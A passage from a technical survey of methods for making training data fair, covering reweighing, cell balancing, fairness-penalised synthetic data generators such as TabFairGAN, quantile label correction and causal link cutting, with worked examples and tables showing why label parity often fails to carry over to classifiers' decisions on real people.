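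Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulated medical data in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. They generated 10,000 people at a time, with three features unrelated to group membership and an outcome such as a disease. The outcome occurred in 10% of group B and, depending on the condition, in about 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A. They trained six types of classifier, with group as an input, on 70% of the records, both with and without reweighing. They then tested the classifiers on the unweighted remainder and repeated the procedure 3,000 times.

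Reweighing made group and label independent in the training data, but it only about halved the gap in logistic regression's predictions on the test data. The gap fell from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points when A had the higher rate, and from 3.8 to 1.7 when A had the lower rate.

The odds formula explains the size of these reductions. In the first case, belonging to A adds 0.70 to the log-odds of a person with given features. The overall rates of 13.5% and 10% differ by only 0.34 in log-odds, because the features already make the outcome nearly certain or nearly impossible for many people. Reweighing removes this overall difference and leaves 0.36, about half of the original effect. In the second case, the overall difference is 0.39, so reweighing leaves 0.31 of the 0.70, and the gap shrank by slightly more than half.

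Ionescu and colleagues were mainly interested in which group the weights harm. The weights pull each group's odds towards those of the whole population. The larger group mostly determines the overall rate, so its odds move less than the smaller group's. When A was a fifth of the population and had the higher rate, its selection rate fell from 12.6% to 11.1% and its true positive rate from 69.3% to 63.2%, which is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The difference in true positive rates between the groups narrowed, but roughly three-quarters of the narrowing came from worse detection in A. When the group with the higher rate was the majority, its true positive rate fell by only 2 points.

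Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every condition, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the parity gap would see an improvement with no drawback. However, the labels in the simulation were correct by design. If doctors had failed to diagnose many cases in one group, its recorded rate would be too low, and raising its predicted risk could correct an error. Whether the shift does harm depends on whether the labels are correct, which cannot be determined from the data alone.

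### Balancing cells to equalise true positive rates

Much of the current work on cell sizes aims for equal opportunity, which compares only people with Y=1. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed theory in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*. They study full balancing, which adds synthetic records until every cell is as large as the largest one. The classifier uses only X, and they always evaluate its fairness on the real population.

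Their theory identifies two ways in which unequal cells can produce unequal true positive rates. In the first, group B has a lower base rate, so its favourable cell is small and has little influence on the position of the decision boundary. Adding records to that cell until B's base rate equals A's raises the log-odds of a favourable label for a person with features x by

log(1 + (OR − 1) × ω(x)).

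OR is the odds of a favourable label in A divided by the odds in B, and ω(x) is the fraction of people with features x and a favourable label who are in B. The increase is therefore largest for people whose features are typical of those in B with a favourable label. If many people in B with a favourable label are just below the threshold, the change moves them above it.

In the second, group B is smaller. A classifier that doesn't use S fits the combined population, which is mostly A. If people in B just below the threshold are more likely to have Y=1 than people in A with the same features, the classifier scores them too low, and increasing B's share of the data raises their scores. This can happen even if each group's distribution stays the same.

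Full balancing removes both imbalances and also makes favourable labels as common as unfavourable ones. Ma and colleagues prove that it narrows the equal-opportunity gap under a set of conditions:

- A has the higher base rate, and neither base rate is above one half.
- A is still the larger group after extra favourable records have raised B's base rate to A's.
- In a band just below the threshold, B is over-represented among people with Y=1, and there are enough such people for a shift in the boundary to matter.
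- Once the base rates are equal, increasing B's share raises the scores of people in that band.
- The balanced classifier does not already have a higher true positive rate in B than in A.

The proven improvement is the sum of three terms minus a penalty. The terms account for base rates, group sizes and the scarcity of favourable labels, and the penalty grows with the square root of the generator's error. If the generator is poor, the penalty can exceed the sum of the three terms.

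The example population fails several of these conditions, and full balancing does not reduce its fairness gaps. The first step equalises the base rates. The odds ratio is 2.08, and B accounts for 64% of the low scorers with Y=1, so this step raises the estimated chance of success for a low scorer from 0.20 to 0.30, still well below one half. No one has a score near the threshold, so no decision changes, even after the remaining steps. The equal-opportunity gap stays at 0.23 and the parity gap at 0.30.

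Some of the gap in true positive rates can remain even under good conditions. Balancing makes the two favourable cells the same size but does not change which features occur in them, so the rates still differ if the balanced classifier's selection region contains a larger share of A's successes than of B's. With more real data and a better generator, the gap converges to that of an ideally balanced classifier. That gap need not be zero, and if it isn't, collecting more data of the same kind cannot remove it.

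The simulations support this. In the main simulation, the training cells held 2,000 favourable and 3,000 unfavourable records for A, and 1,000 and 3,000 for B. Ma and colleagues trained a logistic regression, tested it on 5,000 new records per cell, and averaged the results over 200 runs. They balanced the cells by weighting the records, by SMOTE, which interpolates between neighbouring records in a cell, and by ADASYN, a related method. They also tried their own adaptive method, ACASA, which adds records to individual cells and keeps a change only if, on real validation records, the equal-opportunity gap shrinks and the error rate stays within a set limit.

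| Training data | Equal-opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.2796 | 0.6188 |
| Full balancing by weights | 0.2356 | 0.7346 |
| Full balancing by SMOTE | 0.2138 | 0.7555 |
| Full balancing by ADASYN | 0.2060 | 0.7583 |
| ACASA with weights | 0.1667 | 0.7306 |
| ACASA with SMOTE | 0.1448 | 0.7532 |
| ACASA with ADASYN | 0.1531 | 0.7520 |

Full balancing removed between 16% and 26% of the gap. ACASA with SMOTE removed nearly half, although it did not require equal cells or the same base rate across groups. The training data that came closest to equal opportunity therefore did not have to satisfy label parity.

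The gains in accuracy were measured on a test set with four equal cells, which favours a classifier trained on balanced data. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier trained on unaltered data may still be more accurate in a real population where favourable labels are rarer.

They also observe that, in a large enough population, adding perfect synthetic records to a cell has the same effect as increasing the cell's weight. The advantage of SMOTE and ADASYN over weights in the simulation must therefore come from the new feature combinations they produce in a finite sample. The theorems do not guarantee that advantage. SMOTE places its records on line segments between existing ones, so it may not meet the theory's requirement that synthetic and real cells have nearly the same distribution.

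Small cells are another limitation. When Ma and colleagues reduced B's favourable cell from 1,500 records to as few as 30, the results of balancing became unstable. A generator fitted to 30 people can produce thousands of records, but those records contain no independent information about people outside that group.

On real data from COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute, full balancing narrowed the equal-opportunity gap whether the researchers used weights, SMOTE or a diffusion model. ACASA narrowed it further in each case. In COMPAS, Y=1 means that a person reoffended within two years, so equal opportunity means flagging the same share of male and female reoffenders. This has little to do with giving both sexes equal access to a benefit. When the researchers also set a separate threshold for each sex, full balancing sometimes predicted less well than no balancing.

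None of these results establishes prediction parity, since even equalized odds leaves a gap in selection rates when base rates differ. With the base rates in the simulation's training data, 0.40 for A and 0.25 for B, a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups would select 44% of A and 35% of B. The results of Ma and colleagues support balancing as a way to reduce differences in true positive rates under their conditions, but they do not show that balanced labels lead to equal selection rates.

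### Balanced image data

Images make the problem harder because the features that differ between groups are often ones that nobody has recorded. In an early demonstration, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) used photographs of people from COCO, which lists the objects in each picture, and imSitu, which names the action. The researchers discarded images until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women. They then trained image classifiers without teaching them to recognise gender.

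To measure what remained, they trained a second network to guess a person's gender, first from the correct labels and then from the classifier's outputs. They tested it on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training images | Men | Women | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 16,225 | 6,601 | 67.72% | 70.46% |
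| COCO, balanced | 3,078 | 3,078 | 53.15% | 63.22% |
| imSitu, original | 14,199 | 10,102 | 68.26% | 76.93% |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 | 7,342 | 53.99% | 74.83% |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the classifiers' outputs still revealed a great deal. On imSitu, balancing lowered the success rate of guessing gender from the outputs by only about 2 points. If the outputs had been independent of gender, the rate would have fallen to 50%.

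Wang and colleagues suggested that the classifiers relied on unlabelled features. Suppose the training set contains as many men cooking as women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures. A classifier may then treat a child as evidence of cooking. If children appear more often with women across all the pictures, it will predict cooking for women too often. Equal counts of men and women cooking do not prevent this, because the balancing did not take children into account.

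The classifiers were tested on the original split, where men and women still appear with different objects and actions. Some of the remaining leakage may therefore come from the classifiers correctly recognizing these objects and actions. Balancing also discarded most of the COCO images, which made the classifier worse at its task.

A generative model can now balance a dataset by adding examples of rare combinations of group and label, instead of discarding examples of common ones. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on chest CT scans. Their prompts specified a patient's sex, age group and COVID-19 status. They generated 2,000 images for each of the 20 combinations of two sexes, five age groups and two diagnoses, so that diagnosis was independent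 of sex and age.

They trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 and tested them on real scans from ten groups defined by sex and age. They scored the classifiers on each group by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth.

| Training data | Mean score | Score in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.784 | 0.172 |
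| Real images, with diagnoses balanced | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic images, pooled | 0.852 | 0.31 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic images, pooled | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| 40,000 synthetic images, followed by 585 real ones | 0.805 | 0.524 |

The bottom two rows use almost the same data. Pooling the real and synthetic images gave the worst group a score of 0.157, while training on the synthetic images first and then adjusting the classifier on real ones gave that group 0.524. Both classifiers learned from the same perfectly balanced synthetic cells, so the balance of the data alone doesn't determine how a classifier treats each group. Balance did help, though, because the mean score was about 0.12 lower when Ibrahim and colleagues began with synthetic images that copied the real imbalance.

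Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison with real data. The generator learned from the scans that the paper describes as the test split for these experiments, so the synthetic images may have carried information about the test patients into training. That could raise the scores of every classifier trained on those images, but it would not explain the difference between pooling and training in sequence. The cells may also be less balanced than their names indicate. A separate classifier recognised the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic images it checked, compared with 20% expected by chance. This may partly reflect the classifier's own weakness, but the label "over 80" records only what the prompt requested, so 2,000 images with that label may not look like scans of people over 80.

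## Penalising a generator for unequal label rates

Resizing the cells sets the label rates before any records are generated. A developer can instead train a generator to match the real joint distribution of X, S and Y, with a penalty whenever one group receives favourable labels more often than the other. Training then balances resemblance to the real data against a small gap in label rates.

### TabFairGAN's two phases

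The best-known generator of this kind is *TabFairGAN*, which Amirarsalan Rajabi and Ozlem Ozmen Garibay published in 2021. It is a Wasserstein GAN, which replaces the discriminator with a network called the critic. The critic scores every record and learns to make the average score of real records exceed that of generated ones by as much as possible, within a limit on how sharply the score can change between similar records. With a perfect critic, the difference between these averages is the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic distributions.

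In the first phase of training, the generator learns only to raise the critic's score for its records, which makes them more realistic. In the second phase it minimises

−E_Q[C(x, y, s)] + λ [Q(Y=1 | S=A) − Q(Y=1 | S=B)],

where C is the critic's score and A is the group with the higher base rate. The bracket is the label gap in a batch of generated records, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For the Adult census data, Rajabi and Garibay trained for 170 passes in the first phase and 30 in the second, with λ at 0.5. For COMPAS they used 40 and 30 passes and a λ of 2.2.

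The penalty uses the signed gap, so it keeps falling after the gap reaches zero and group B overtakes group A. Suppose that the critic is perfect and the generator turns randomly chosen favourable labels in A into unfavourable ones. Each change adds a fixed amount to the Wasserstein distance and subtracts a fixed amount from the penalty. If λ is large enough for the first change to lower the loss, the changes that push the gap below zero lower it too. Real critics are imperfect and the second phase is short, so training can stop near parity, but the loss does not make parity the target. Penalising the absolute value of the gap would make it the target.

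### Results on four datasets

Rajabi and Garibay trained the generator five times on each dataset and fitted a decision tree to the synthetic records. They measured the tree's accuracy on real records held back from training. Presumably they measured its selection rates on the same records, though they do not say so explicitly.

| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Label gap, real data | Label gap, synthetic data | Prediction gap after synthetic training | Accuracy after real training | Accuracy after synthetic training |
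|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.195 | 0.009 ± 0.027 | 0.082 ± 0.038 | 0.816 | 0.773 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 0.126 | 0.001 ± 0.011 | 0.060 ± 0.056 | 0.879 | 0.854 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.258 | 0.009 ± 0.102 | 0.208 ± 0.072 | 0.903 | 0.860 |
| Law School, race | 0.302 | 0.024 ± 0.036 | 0.153 ± 0.072 | 0.854 | 0.847 |

The synthetic label gap is close to zero in every row, while the prediction gap ranges from 0.06 to 0.21. The label gaps understate the disparity in individual runs because they are averages of signed numbers, and runs that favour opposite groups cancel out. On COMPAS the standard deviation is 0.102, so a typical synthetic dataset missed parity by about ten percentage points in one direction or the other.

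COMPAS also has the largest prediction gap. The label in this version of the data is the risk score the COMPAS tool assigned. Rajabi and Garibay found a correlation of 0.757 between that score and one feature, the person's supervision level. They concluded that the remaining gap came partly from proxies like this one.

For comparison, they tried the repair method of Feldman and colleagues, which moves each group's feature values towards a common distribution. On the Bank Marketing data, the repaired dataset had a label gap of 0.122, almost as large as the original's. The tree trained on it nevertheless had a prediction gap of only 0.050, slightly below TabFairGAN's 0.060, though its accuracy was lower, at 0.776. A dataset's label gap therefore poorly predicted the prediction gap of a tree trained on it.

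### What the penalty controls

The penalty depends only on the share of favourable labels in each of the two synthetic groups, not on the features. A generator can bring the gap between these shares to zero by assigning the sensitive attribute S at random, by changing how many records have each combination of S and label, or by many other changes that have different consequences for real people.

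One such change leaves everybody's group and features alone. In the example population, suppose that the generator lowers the chance of a favourable label by 0.09 for everyone in A and raises it by 0.09 for everyone in B:

| Share with Y=1 in the synthetic data | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Low scorers | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Everyone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

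Label parity now holds exactly, but most high scorers still succeed and most low scorers do not. A model trained on the test score therefore selects the high scorers as before, and its gap on the real population remains 0.30.

The realism term makes an outcome like this likely. In the real records, high scorers succeed far more often than low scorers, so the critic rates a generator lower if it weakens this relationship. The generator can equalise the label rates without weakening the relationship, and the penalty does not separately reward weakening it. The prediction gap can still narrow somewhat as a side effect of how the generator moves records around, which would explain why the results differ so much between datasets.

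When Rajabi and Garibay varied the penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.7, they measured the synthetic label gap and the classifier's accuracy, but not the classifier's parity gap. In *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues (2022) reproduced some of the original results, then used real data to evaluate classifiers trained on TabFairGAN's synthetic records. Over most of the range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, the synthetic labels were close to parity, but the classifiers' decisions could still have a large parity gap.

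The discrepancy disappeared at both ends of the penalty range. A very small penalty barely constrains the generator, so the gap in the synthetic labels remains clearly visible. With a very large penalty, Eitan and colleagues found that the generator collapses and gives its records the most common label. A classifier trained on such records makes the same decision about everyone, which satisfies parity but on Adult would mean rejecting everyone.

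Partial versions of this failure are harder to notice. In *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024), a classifier trained on TabFairGAN's output for one dataset had an AUROC of 0.501 on real test records, compared with 0.677 after training on real data. A small parity gap is easy to achieve when a classifier ranks people no better than chance, because random scores are distributed alike in every group. On Adult, too, the tree's accuracy of 0.773 is only about one percentage point higher than it would be if everybody were rejected.

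*Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) uses the term "naively fair synthetic data" for records that satisfy parity themselves but do not lead to fair decisions.

### A commercial synthesizer

A second generator from 2021 appeared to do better. *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup, 2021) added a penalty for departures from parity to an existing neural generator, and minimised a weighted sum of the penalty and the usual accuracy loss. Tiwald and Ebert worked for MOSTLY AI, which sells software for generating synthetic data, and Ebert and Soukup also presented the approach on the company's website.

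They generated a synthetic version of Adult 50 times. In the real data, about 10% of women and 30% of men have a high income, a ratio of 0.33. In the synthetic data, the figures were 22% and 25%, a ratio of 0.88. This passes the four-fifths rule, a common standard requiring a ratio of at least 0.8. The overall share of high earners and the share of each sex stayed the same, and the correlations between other pairs of columns stayed close to the real ones.

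To test whether proxies could bring the bias back, they added an artificial feature that equals 1 for 90% of women and 10% of men. After they trained the generator with the penalty, the feature was still strongly correlated with sex, but its correlation with income had fallen sharply. They concluded that the penalty "also successfully accounts for (hidden) proxy attributes".

That conclusion is too broad. The artificial feature is related to income only through sex, so it stops predicting income once sex does. In the example population, however, people with high test scores succeed more often than those with low scores within each group, and equal label rates leave that relationship in place. Education and working hours in Adult are probably more like the test score than the artificial feature, since both can affect earnings regardless of sex.

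To examine decisions, Tiwald and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the real and the synthetic data, with sex among the inputs, and tested both on real people. Training on synthetic instead of real data lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 84.1%. It also lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of high earners a model finds with the share of its selections that are correct, from 67.0% to 59.8%. They reported fairness only as plots of the predicted scores for men and women, with no selection rates to compare with TabFairGAN's gap of 0.082. The two curves largely overlap after synthetic training, which is encouraging. But part of the improvement may come from removing the model's direct use of sex, which many developers would have ruled out anyway.

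Penalising unequal label rates separately for sex and race can leave disparities between combinations of the two. If the four combinations were equally common and every white man and Black woman, but nobody else, received a favourable label, each sex and each race would have a rate of 50% and both penalties would be zero. Tiwald and colleagues therefore compared all four combinations. The rates moved much closer together, although some difference remained.

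### Later penalties and the choice of test data

In 2018, Xu and colleagues called training on synthetic data and testing on real data the only setting "meaningful in practice". Not all later work does this. Sarmin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data*, combined a TabFairGAN-style penalty with a second penalty for generated records that are too close to real people's records. They tested accuracy on real records but measured parity only in the labels of the generated data. On Bank Marketing, one version reduced the label gap to zero. On Adult, their two versions had gaps of 0.08 and 0.11, no better than the 0.07 they reported for the real data. That 0.07 is far below the 0.195 in Rajabi and Garibay's table, so the two teams must have calculated the gap differently.

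The penalty divides by the number of records from each group in a batch, so the loss is undefined when a batch has no members of one group. Sarmin and colleagues report that training at first failed for this reason. They added small constants to the losses, limited the size of the updates, and switched the penalties on only after the generator had learned to produce realistic records.

### Resampling the leaves of a decision tree

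Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues (2025), in *TABFAIRGDT*, replaced the penalty with a direct change to a decision tree. Their generator produces each record one column at a time. For each column, it fits a tree that predicts the column from the earlier ones, sends the partial synthetic record down the tree to a leaf (an end point), and draws from the real values there. It generates the features first, then the sensitive attribute, then the label.

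The fairness step applies only to the label. A tree fitted to the real data predicts Y from X alone, and each leaf contains people with similar features. The algorithm calculates how much reversing each leaf's decision would reduce the tree's parity gap and how much accuracy it would cost. It picks leaves with the best ratio of the two until the gap is gone. Then it changes the chance p of a favourable label in each chosen leaf to

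(1 − λ)p + λ(1 − p).

This constrains a different quantity than TabFairGAN's penalty does. The gap in the calculation comes from applying a feature-based decision rule to real records, so the algorithm has to weaken the link between the label and the features that separate the groups.

The example population has only one feature, so its tree has two leaves. Rejecting the high scorers would close the gap but lower accuracy by 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. Accepting the low scorers would also close it but lower accuracy by 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, so the algorithm chooses the high-scoring leaf. With λ at 0.3, the leaf's chance of a favourable label falls from 0.80 to 0.62. A classifier trained on the new labels still selects every high scorer, and the gap remains 0.30. With λ at 1, the chance falls to 0.20, the same as for low scorers, and the classifier selects nobody. Parity makes the test useless here because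 there is no other feature to use. In a larger dataset, the algorithm can choose leaves that contribute a lot to the gap and little to accuracy.

Panagiotou and colleagues measured parity on real test data that no generator had seen. They trained LightGBM, a classifier built from many decision trees, on each generator's output and compared the results with those of LightGBM trained on real data. They ran every generator at its strongest fairness setting. TabularARGN, a newer product of MOSTLY AI, applies its fairness constraint only when it generates the label, as TABFAIRGDT does.

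| Prediction gap on real test data | Real training data | TABFAIRGDT | TabularARGN | TabFairGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.178 | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.043 |
| Dutch Census | 0.188 | 0.062 | 0.144 | 0.163 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.071 |
| KDD Census | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.181 |
| US census survey, Utah | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.086 |
| US census survey, Alabama | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.025 |

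The sensitive attribute is sex in every row except Bank Marketing, where it is marital status. Panagiotou and colleagues report that TABFAIRGDT narrowed the gap by 48% on average and lowered the AUROC by less than 2%. It was the only one of the three to narrow the gap substantially on the Dutch data, and it never widened a gap. About half of the original gap remained at the strongest setting, probably because the algorithm closes the gap for the yes-or-no decisions of one tree, while LightGBM learns a different rule from the resampled labels.

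TabFairGAN's results confirm that a label penalty can have unpredictable effects. It achieved the smallest gap on three datasets, with an AUROC on Adult of 0.830, compared with 0.926 after training on real data. On Bank Marketing and KDD Census, which both have few favourable labels, its data produced larger gaps than the real data did, nearly four times as large on KDD Census.

Panagiotou and colleagues also looked for impossible records in the synthetic versions of Adult. TabFairGAN and TabularARGN both generated male wives and female husbands, which do not occur in the real data the researchers used. TABFAIRGDT did not, because it does not change the features when it enforces fairness. The researchers suggest that impossible records may reduce a gap by confusing the classifier. As with random assignment, however, mixing up sex and marital role does not reduce the gap unless the relationship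 between role and income also weakens.

### A kernel measure of independence

All these methods equalise the rates of only one label. If a bank publishes synthetic data with equal loan approval rates, another user may train a model on it to predict income, which the penalty did not cover. Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, therefore tried to make every other column independent of S. Their generator, FLIP, also limits how much any one real person's data can influence the output.

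The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion measures dependence with kernels, which are functions that score how similar two items are. It measures how closely the items' similarities on one variable match their similarities on another. With suitable kernels, its population value is zero only if the variables are independent. FLIP uses a rescaled version, centred kernel alignment, to compare the activations inside its neural network for the two groups. In the first phase of training, the network learns to reproduce the data. The second phase rewards similar activations across groups and penalises departures from what the network learned in the first.

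High alignment is weaker evidence than the paper's title implies. Let M_A and M_B be tables of activations, with a row for each person in the group and a column for each unit of the network. For the linear kernel, the alignment works out as

⟨M_AᵀM_A, M_BᵀM_B⟩ / (‖M_AᵀM_A‖ ‖M_BᵀM_B‖),

where the angle brackets multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. Each matrix records how strongly pairs of units are active together in a group. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when one matrix is a multiple of the other, which can happen even if the two groups' distributions differ.

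Even complete independence in the synthetic data would not be enough to show fairness, because a generator can achieve it by assigning S at random. Hyrup and colleagues recognise this problem and use two measures of the synthetic data. The first is the balanced error rate of a classifier that guesses S. For the second, they use another classifier to infer each record's group from its features, sort the records into clusters, and check whether the inferred groups are spread evenly among the clusters.

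Compared with real data and averaged over four datasets, FLIP without its privacy constraint raised the balanced error rate by 67%, made the clusters 27% more even, and lowered AUROC by about 10%. TabFairGAN raised the error rate by only 7% and made the clusters 9% less even. This is consistent with its penalty, which equalises label rates and leaves the other columns largely unchanged.

Hyrup and colleagues report parity in decisions only in charts. On Adult, they treated each column in turn as the label, trained LightGBM to predict it, and compared the predictions for men and women. They used cross-validation, with the same unseen test records for every method. The gaps between men and women generally shrank as FLIP's fairness weight increased, though not at every step. For most columns, including marital status, age and working hours, FLIP had smaller gaps than its competitors. For income,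 it became competitive at higher weights, even though income was never designated as the label during its training.

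## Changing labels or causal links so that parity reaches real decisions

A penalty on label rates does not control what a classifier learns from the features. In *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, Ivona Krchova, Michael Platzer and Paul Tiwald of MOSTLY AI therefore started from the classifier's decisions about real people. They noted that a developer can produce "naively fair" data, in which only the labels satisfy parity, by resampling favourable records from the disadvantaged group until the label rates match. They wanted data that would lead to strong parity in decisions about real people, with equal selection rates across groups at every threshold.

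### Matching the groups' chances by quantile

Their method leaves each synthetic person's features and group alone and changes only labels. On the Adult census data, where women are the disadvantaged group, it has four steps:

1. Train a generator on 80% of the real records and sample synthetic records from it.
2. Train a classifier on the synthetic records to estimate each person's chance of a favourable label.
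3. Take 100 evenly spaced quantiles of the women's chances and 100 of the men's. Fit a linear function f that maps the women's quantiles onto the men's as closely as possible.
4. Apply f to each woman's chance p, and redraw her label with the new probability.

The method redraws the label with probability λf(p) + (1 − λ)p, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. The developer can change λ, or choose another label or sensitive attribute, without retraining the generator.

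The correction can carry over to real people because the synthetic features still differ between the groups as they do in reality. Let g(x, s) be the final probability of a positive label for a person with features x in group s. After a full correction, g has nearly the same distribution among synthetic women as among synthetic men. If the generator has preserved the relationship between features and sex, the same is true among real women and men. A classifier that learns g then selects nearly equal shares of women and men at any threshold.

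Krchova and colleagues therefore wrote that the method succeeds only if the generator preserves the real distribution and the user's classifier can predict the label about as well as the generator can.

They tested the method on Adult and on the 2001 Dutch census, where the favourable label is a prestigious occupation. They generated ten synthetic versions of each dataset, trained classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on the 20% of real records they had held back. The gaps below are absolute gaps averaged over 101 thresholds from 0 to 1. The classifier is CatBoost, which combines many decision trees.

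| Training data | Adult gap | Adult AUROC | Dutch gap | Dutch AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.194 | 0.928 | 0.292 | 0.914 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0 | 0.197 | 0.921 | 0.293 | 0.911 |
| Synthetic, λ = 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.912 | 0.143 | 0.901 |
| Synthetic, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.890 | 0.020 | 0.863 |

Three other tree-based classifiers gave similar results, with average gaps of at most 0.02 after the full correction. The standard deviation across thresholds was only about 0.01, so the gap was small at almost every threshold, not just on average.

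The researchers had a commercial interest in this result, because they used their employer's generator and the company sells the feature. *TabularARGN* (Tiwald, Krchova and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 method for the fairness option in the company's newer, open-source generator.

### Whether the classifier knows the group

Krchova and colleagues did not state whether their classifiers received sex as an input, but the classifiers probably did. The researchers named two columns they dropped from Adult, and sex was not one of them. The slides for *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* also show a corrected table that still has the sensitive column beside the new label.

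The Dutch results are consistent with this. When one group has the higher selection rate at every threshold, the average gap over thresholds equals the difference between the groups' average scores. For a well-calibrated classifier that uses sex, this difference matches the gap in base rates. Nearly 63% of men and 33% of women in the Dutch data have a prestigious occupation, a gap of 0.30, and the measured gap was 0.292. A classifier that doesn't use sex would usually show a smaller gap, unless the other features explained the whole difference between men and women.

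The example population shows why this matters. Group A's chances are 0.8 for high scorers and 0.2 for low scorers, and 60% of the group score high. For B's chances to have the same distribution, 60% of B must have a chance of 0.8, but only 30% of B score high. The correction therefore has to raise the chances of low scorers in B, to 0.46 on average:

| Share with Y=1 after full correction | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
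|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Low scorers | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Everyone | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A model whose only input is the test score learns the values in the right-hand column. It selects the high scorers, and its gap on the real population is still 0.30. A rule based on the test alone reaches parity only by ignoring the score, so no other correction to the labels could close the gap without making the test useless.

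A decision-maker has more options if they also know each person's group. To select 45% of each group, they could take three quarters of A's high scorers, all of B's high scorers, and about a fifth of B's low scorers. This satisfies parity and still favours high scorers within each group.

However, a model trained on the corrected labels would not learn this rule, because the test has only two results and the model cannot rank B's low scorers. It rejects them all at a threshold of 0.5 and accepts them all at 0.4. Quantile matching works better with many distinct scores. If every person had a different mark, the method would assign each member of B the chance of the person at the same rank in A. A model given both the mark and the group could then select equal shares of A and B at any threshold, in effect by setting a lower pass mark for B.

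Such a rule treats two people with the same mark differently because of their group, which is disparate treatment. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on why the groups' marks differ. If the test underestimates members of B, a lower pass mark for them may correct that error. In the example, the test does not underestimate them, since people with the same mark are equally likely to succeed in either group.

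Withholding S from the final model does not necessarily avoid this problem. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines methods that use the sensitive attribute in training to reduce disparate impact but leave it out of the classifier's inputs. When other features correlate with the attribute, these methods treat the groups differently through those features. They also treat members of the same group differently, depending on how typical of the group each person appears. They generally lose more accuracy for a given reduction in disparate impact than a rule that uses the attribute directly.

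In the Adult dataset, the values "husband" and "wife" reveal the sex of most married people. A classifier trained on corrected labels, but without the sex column, could therefore still favour women listed as wives. It would be less able to favour unmarried women, whose records give weaker clues to their sex.

In a product post, MOSTLY AI instead says that a model trained on its corrected data treats sex and race as "neutral". As evidence, it reports that LightGBM's average predicted chance of a high income changed from 11% to 23% for women and from 30% to 24% for men. But men's and women's features still differ in the test data, so the averages can only converge if the model relies less on those features or compensates for them by using sex or its proxies, and compensating is not neutral treatment.

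### Equal average chances

Krchova and colleagues matched whole distributions. Loukas and Chung (2023), in *Demographic Parity*, required only equal rates of each label, but added two conditions meant to make parity carry over to real data. Their synthetic distribution Q must satisfy

- parity: Q(y, s) = P(y) × P(s)
- utility: Q(x, y) = P(x, y)
- realism: Q(x, s) = P(x, s).

They chose the distribution closest to the real data among those that meet all three conditions. They found it by iterative proportional fitting, which rescales a table of probabilities to satisfy each condition in turn, repeating until all three hold.

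Without the utility and realism conditions, the closest distribution is the one that reweighing produces. Loukas and Chung therefore also tested how well models trained on reweighed data work on real people. On Adult, with sex and race as sensitive attributes, random forests trained on data that met only the parity condition were less biased than forests trained on unadjusted data, but the disparity reappeared on real test records. When the training data met all three conditions, the disparity disappeared apart from sampling error.

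In the example population, the closest distribution that meets the three conditions gives high scorers a chance of 0.74 in A and 0.93 in B. For low scorers, the chances are 0.07 and 0.27. The average chance over the real members of each group is 0.47 in both. But a model with a threshold of 0.5 selects every high scorer and nobody else, so its selection rates differ by 0.30 between the groups, even though it takes each person's group as an input.

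The three conditions guarantee equal selection rates only if the decision-maker selects people by lottery, so that someone with a chance of 0.74 is selected 74% of the time. When Loukas and Chung used the fair distribution as a classifier, they averaged its probabilities within each group, which has the same effect as a lottery. Most lenders and employers would instead select everyone above a threshold, and equal average chances don't guarantee equal selection rates under a threshold.

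### Cutting causal links

Van Breugel and colleagues designed their generator, DECAF, to remove the influences that make a label depend on the sensitive attribute. It uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The graph must have no cycles and must include any variable that affects two others. A developer can draw the graph from knowledge of the subject or estimate it from the data.

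DECAF's generator has a small network for each column. Each network receives only the column's direct causes and random noise, and the generator produces the columns in causal order. To cut the link from education to income, for example, the developer gives the income network an education level drawn at random from the whole population. The synthetic person keeps their education level in the finished record, but it no longer affects their income. Because the developer cuts links during sampling, one trained generator can produce several datasets with different links removed.

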